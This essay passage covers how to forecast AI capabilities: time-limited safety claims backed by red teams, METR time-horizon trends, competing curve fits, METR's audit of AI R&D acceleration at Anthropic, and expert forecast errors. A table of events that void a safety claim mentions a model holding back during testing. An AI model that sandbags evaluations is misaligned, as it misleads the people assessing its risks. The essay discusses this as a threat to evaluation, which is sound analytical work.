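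With a threshold of 60%, a score of 40%, an allowance of 10 points, and a gain of 11.7 points per tenfold increase, the period is about ten months if there is one tenfold increase a year. With the steeper gain of 22.7 points, it is about five months. A cautious developer would choose the shorter period. If the allowance were 26 points, as GPT-4's history on SWE-bench Lite might suggest, the result would be negative and the developer couldn't make the claim.

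The formula has every weakness of the compute curve, and it also adds the effects of the scaffold and the compute together, though they often aren't additive. It is useful mainly because using it requires the developer to state assumptions that other people can dispute.

A full claim might read: "For five months after this test, no group of up to ten people with a million dollars, using the model through our service, will have more than a 1% chance of building a working browser exploit with it." The developer would support it with a red team that had more people, money and time than the group described. Several events would void the claim before the five months were over:

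| Event | Why the claim no longer holds |
|---|---|
| Someone steals or publishes the weights | Attackers can fine-tune the model, and the developer can't restrict access |
| A new scaffold beats the red team's by more than the allowance | The red team no longer stands in for the attacker |
| Compute becomes cheaper faster than expected | A million dollars buys more than the forecast assumed |
| The developer adds new tools or lets users fine-tune the model | The test didn't cover these conditions |
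| Researchers find that the model held back in the test | The measured score was too low |

*Position* suggests that developers watch for these events by following public leaderboards for AI agents, code-sharing sites and social media, and by exchanging information about attackers with other organisations. This should catch published scaffolds, but a criminal group or an intelligence agency will probably keep a good one secret. The allowance therefore has to cover some private progress as well.

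The developer should also decide in advance what happens if the date passes without a new test. After that date, the evidence no longer supports the safety claim, though the claim may still be true. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer could limit access to the riskiest uses until the red team has finished. If the weights are published, it can only warn the people who would have to defend against an attack.

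## Forecasts of later models compared with results

A developer can retest a model it already has, but to plan next year's safeguards it must forecast what models that nobody has trained yet will be able to do. Some of these forecasts are now old enough to check. They don't all depend on treating capability as a fixed hidden quantity, because a trend can be regular without one. For example, a city's electricity use may rise steadily for years even though it is the sum of millions of separate decisions. But forecasters need to measure each model under similar conditions.

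### Predicting a score in two steps

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, first predict a general ability score for future models and then convert it into a benchmark score. In the first step they fit a straight line through the best models of each period:

*z* = *cx* + *d*,

where *x* is the release date and *z* the ability score. In the second they fit an S-curve to all the models:

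*y* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*ez* + *f*))),

where *y* is the share of benchmark tasks that a model solves.

They tried two ability scores. One was the largest common component of several benchmarks. The other was a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. To test the method, they divided 38 models into four groups by release date, fitted the curves to the earlier groups and predicted the next group's results on six benchmarks. They also tried training compute in place of the date, and direct forecasts without an ability score. These were the typical errors for the best models, in percentage points:

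| Forecast from | No ability score | Elo rating | Common component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |

Using an ability score made forecasts from release dates more accurate, but using the Elo rating made forecasts from compute much less accurate. Few models were the best of their period, so the smaller differences may be noise.

Pimpale and colleagues then made a real forecast, using Elo ratings because nearly every leading model has one. They ran 17 models in a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and limited each run to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. They based a "low-elicitation" forecast on these results and added the best results from public leaderboards for a "high-elicitation" forecast. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in their scaffold but 62.2% in the best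 public one.

The paper forecast scores for January 2026 of 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation, though elsewhere it gives 55% and 85%. The best public score by then was about 81%, so the high forecast was four to six points too high. The low forecast was too low. Nobody seems to have repeated the exact test, but the SWE-bench team's 100-line scaffold had already reached 65% in July 2025.

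Pimpale and colleagues expected elaborate scaffolds to score at least 30 points higher than simple ones, but the real gap was probably 16 points or less. They had warned that their method left out reasoning models' use of extra inference compute and might be too conservative. This omission is a likely reason for the error in the low forecast, because newer models can do much of the planning and checking that older ones needed a scaffold for.

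The high forecast's closeness to the reported score is also less impressive than it looks. OpenAI's audit found serious flaws in about 16% of the benchmark's issues, so a system that solved only the sound issues would score about 84%. Pimpale and colleagues had assumed that scores could reach 100%. Leaked answers, on the other hand, may have raised scores. A forecast can therefore come close to the reported score without being a good guide to how well models fix new bugs.

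Pimpale and colleagues call the ability score a measure of "latent general capabilities", but their method requires only that Elo ratings keep rising at the same rate and that a given rating keeps corresponding to the same score in a given scaffold. They fit separate curves for low and high elicitation, so they don't treat the score as independent of conditions.

### Extending the time-horizon trend

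Time horizons can be forecast more simply, by extending the trend line. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR added that the doubling time might have fallen to between three and five months in 2024, although *METR time horizons now 10x year* points out that this estimate rested on only six data points.

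We can check both rates against later models. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a horizon of 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, from December 2024. OpenAI released Astra 21 months later. Starting from o1, the different rates predict these horizons for September 2026:

| Doubling time | Predicted horizon |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 5 hours |
| 5 months | 12 hours |
| 4 months | 25 hours |
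| 3 months | 85 hours |

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR post from November 2026, presented new measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models including Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, the seven-month trend was too low by a factor of seven or eight, while the faster range contained the result. The seven-month trend gave the worse forecast, despite using a longer record, because the rate had changed.

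METR changed its tasks along the way, so the comparison isn't like for like. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, explains that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Paying several people to complete a task costs more the longer it takes, so a horizon of a week probably depends more on estimates than a horizon of an hour did.

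METR needed the longer tasks because the old ones were becoming too easy for good models. To measure a model's horizon, testers need tasks that it fails as well as tasks that it completes. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January set took people eight hours or more, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. Lee reports that METR put the model's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, going from 5 hours to 66 would take more than 13 months. One measurement this uncertain can't show whether progress has sped up, although a line through many models is more reliable. That line also depends on which models are tested, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that limited capacity may lead it to skip some releases.

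The November update also tested judgement, with much weaker results. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. In another task, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

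The time-horizon trend supports a narrow forecast, about well-defined tasks with answers that a computer can check. If the time horizon measured a general stock of capability, we would also expect a model that can do a week of programming to produce at least a few useful evaluations. Epoch AI came to a similar view from other data. The three measures on which it found faster progress were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily check answers and therefore use reinforcement learning. It found no speed-up on another test, WeirdML V2, but had too little early data there to be confident.

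### Whether growth had already turned

In February 2026, before most of these results, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data fitted a levelling-off equally well. They took METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and fitted an S-curve:

*h* = *γ* / (1 + exp(−(*δ*<sub>1</sub>*d* + *δ*<sub>2</sub>))),

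where *h* is the horizon, *d* the release date and *γ* the ceiling. Growth on such a curve speeds up until a turning point and then slows down. The best fit put the turning point at 6 June 2025, eight months in the past.

This can be checked, because an S-curve of this kind is at half its ceiling when it turns. The leading horizon was 40 minutes in December 2024 and about three hours in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. The curve should therefore have been below three hours at its proposed turning point in June, which puts its ceiling below six hours. Almost as soon as the paper appeared, Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of 12 hours seemed to exceed that ceiling, but the interval reached down to 5 hours, so the result didn't settle the matter. A horizon of a work week does settle it, unless the new tasks exaggerate horizons more than sixfold.

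The S-curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues measured errors in time, while METR fits its line to the logarithm of time. Measured in time, a 20-minute error counts the same for a four-minute horizon as for a three-hour one, so the fit depends mostly on the last few models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two curves aren't directly comparable and say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

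They also proposed a more interesting model, in which the horizon is a product of two technologies:

*h* = *γ*<sub>1</sub> × base × (1 + *γ*<sub>2</sub> × reasoning).

The model multiplies base ability, which is ability without step-by-step reasoning, by the contribution from reasoning, and each follows its own S-curve. Because the growth rates of multiplied quantities add, a new technology can keep the total growing quickly while an older one levels off, so the total can look exponential for a long time. The fit put the turning point for base ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. The model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then falls below it.

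So far the results are above both curves. With a seven-month doubling time, GPT-5's three hours would become about nine hours by July 2026, but Astra reached a work week only two months later. Few models have appeared since the predicted turning point, so we can't yet rule out a slowdown. Ge and colleagues could also explain any continued growth by adding another breakthrough to the product. That may fairly describe how technology develops, but it makes the general idea hard to refute.

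Part of the dispute is about the scale. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* mentions a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, if the horizon doubles every four months, progress is exponential when measured in minutes but linear on the index, at 15 points a year. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that without units of constant size we can't say whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall".

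A forecaster can still predict when a model will first pass a particular test under particular conditions, because that date doesn't change when someone relabels the capability axis.

### Progress at Anthropic

The main danger in extending a trend line is that the rate of progress may change, and METR has tried to measure such a change directly. Between August and October 2026, its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they estimated progress on the company's own index of benchmarks had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

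The 95% interval is wide for a forecaster. Suppose an index used to rise by 10 points a year, and every five points doubles the time horizon. At the old rate, the horizon would grow 4-fold in a year. At 1.9 times the old rate, it would grow 14-fold, and at the two ends of the interval, 8-fold or 49-fold.

The estimate also depends on models that outsiders can't test. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's data included three internal models better than any the public had seen. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.) Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He thinks one could argue from the public models alone that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate.

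METR is confident that faster growth in computing power isn't the reason for the acceleration. Its best guess is that about 80% of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, but it considers that figure very uncertain. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. He adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, so its rate may not match the whole field's.

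Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but it says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics also question how well METR can check a company whose cooperation it needs. The figure of 1.9 is probably the best available estimate of its kind, but outsiders have to take much of it on trust.

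METR gives reasons why the forecast could be too high or too low. It could exaggerate the acceleration because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But progress could speed up further if AI takes over more of the research.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considers what would happen if the acceleration compounds, in which case a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But one change of slope isn't enough to determine whether the rate has moved to a new level or will keep rising. On the index that used to gain 10 points a year, a steady rate of 19 points a year gives 38 points in two years, while a rate that rises by the same factor again in the second year gives 55. METR's measurements so far don't distinguish between these cases, which differ by more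 than three doublings of the time horizon.

Since the index has no natural unit, the ratio measures how much faster Anthropic's models are rising on this index, not how much faster the company is adding capability. This matters because Anthropic uses such a ratio as a threshold. According to Cotra, its safety policy calls for action when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and when AI is a plausible cause. Cotra believes the company has crossed that line. A ratio of 2 is well inside METR's interval, so the index alone can't show whether it has.

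### Records of real work

Benchmark trends could be accurate and still give the wrong impression of what AI does at work. Naam compares them with records from OpenAI and Google of tasks that agents attempted inside the two companies. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, the agents could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on the Epoch index and METR's chart were about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long. The scenario *AI 2027*, which forecast very rapid progress, was off by a factor of more than 100. Naam also argues that the gap is growing.

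The 16 minutes include an upward adjustment for vague or impossible tasks and broken tools. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the company gives these success rates for its own agents:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures seem to show quick progress, which is surprising if Naam is right. A rough calculation that fits a METR-type curve to each month's two figures, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths, helps explain this. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The exact numbers are unreliable, because each month has only two points and 80% is far outside the data. But they suggest that the agents got much better at occasionally finishing long tasks without getting much more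 reliable on short ones, so how fast progress looks depends on the success rate used to measure it.

Agents' success rates also depend on the type of work. In OpenAI's breakdown, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

One reply to Naam is that benchmarks and workplace records measure human time differently. METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, and he acknowledges that an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster. Dividing his gaps by the full factor of ten leaves them at three to four times, which is still large but much less alarming for the benchmarks. Workplace records could also understate progress if researchers give agents harder jobs as the agents improve.

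Another reply is that exponential growth soon closes even a large gap. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest rate. This is true only if performance at work grows as fast as performance on the benchmark, and Naam's main point is that it grows more slowly at 80% success.

The essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR staff member, gives contrary examples. Agents have written a web browser and a C compiler, and have adapted a very large game to another system. The results weren't perfect, but such projects would take people weeks or months, much longer than the agents' measured time horizons. The projects were all very well specified, unlike most of the work in the company records.

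Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists features of real work that METR's tasks mostly leave out. A computer scores every task, none involves working with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. That seems too strong, since OpenAI's own records also show a large rise on long tasks in seven months. But he and Naam are right that nobody should read a one-week horizon as a week of ordinary office work.

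The benchmark and the company records describe similar models under different conditions, and each trend is useful for forecasting results under its own conditions. Someone who treats capability as a fixed hidden quantity might say that the benchmark shows the model's real capability and that workplace conditions merely obscure it. But vague instructions and unreliable tools are among the conditions that matter when forecasting how quickly AI will speed up research.

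### Expert judgement and the difficulty of tasks

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how accurate predictions are, held a tournament for AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions. It asked them when an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The experts did better, but both groups expected much slower progress.

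People closer to the technology have made the same mistake. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's 95% interval for Anthropic is entirely above that range, although its broader range of 1.3 to 3 just touches it. The METR staff member had expected agents to still fail about half of 24-hour tasks at the end of 2026, but dropped that forecast early in the year. That seems to have been the right decision, since horizons are now at about a work week.

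The errors go in both directions, since *AI 2027* expected far too much of agents in real work. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, as reinforcement learning used a sizable share of developers' compute. Growth hadn't clearly slowed by November 2026, but the prediction also covers 2027. The right correction to an expert forecast depends on whether the question is about a benchmark or a workplace, so we can't simply make all the forecasts more optimistic.

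Ege Erdil, a researcher who has written for Epoch AI, argues that forecasters should start from how difficult a task is, not from what current systems can do. Current performance mostly reflects problems that developers have already solved, which may have been the easier ones. Human intuition about difficulty can also be badly wrong. Computers beat the best chess players decades before any robot could reliably tidy an unfamiliar kitchen, although most people find tidying much easier. So a forecaster should look at what a task requires, such as how much there is to learn, how many steps depend on one another and how quickly a mistake shows up.

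METR's results on judgement fit this approach fairly well. A programmer can run a test and learn within seconds whether the code works, but it may take months to find out whether a new evaluation was useful. A forecaster could have predicted from this difference that models would improve faster at writing code than at designing evaluations, whatever their average score.

Forecasting from task difficulty is hard to check because the people who do it seldom give dates and probabilities. The experts who were wrong about the Olympiad presumably considered difficulty too. Difficulty also isn't a fixed property of a task. A ten-step job that a model almost always fails becomes manageable with a program that checks each step. A forecaster who gives each task one permanent level of difficulty makes much the same assumption about tasks as someone who treats a model's capability as a fixed quantity.
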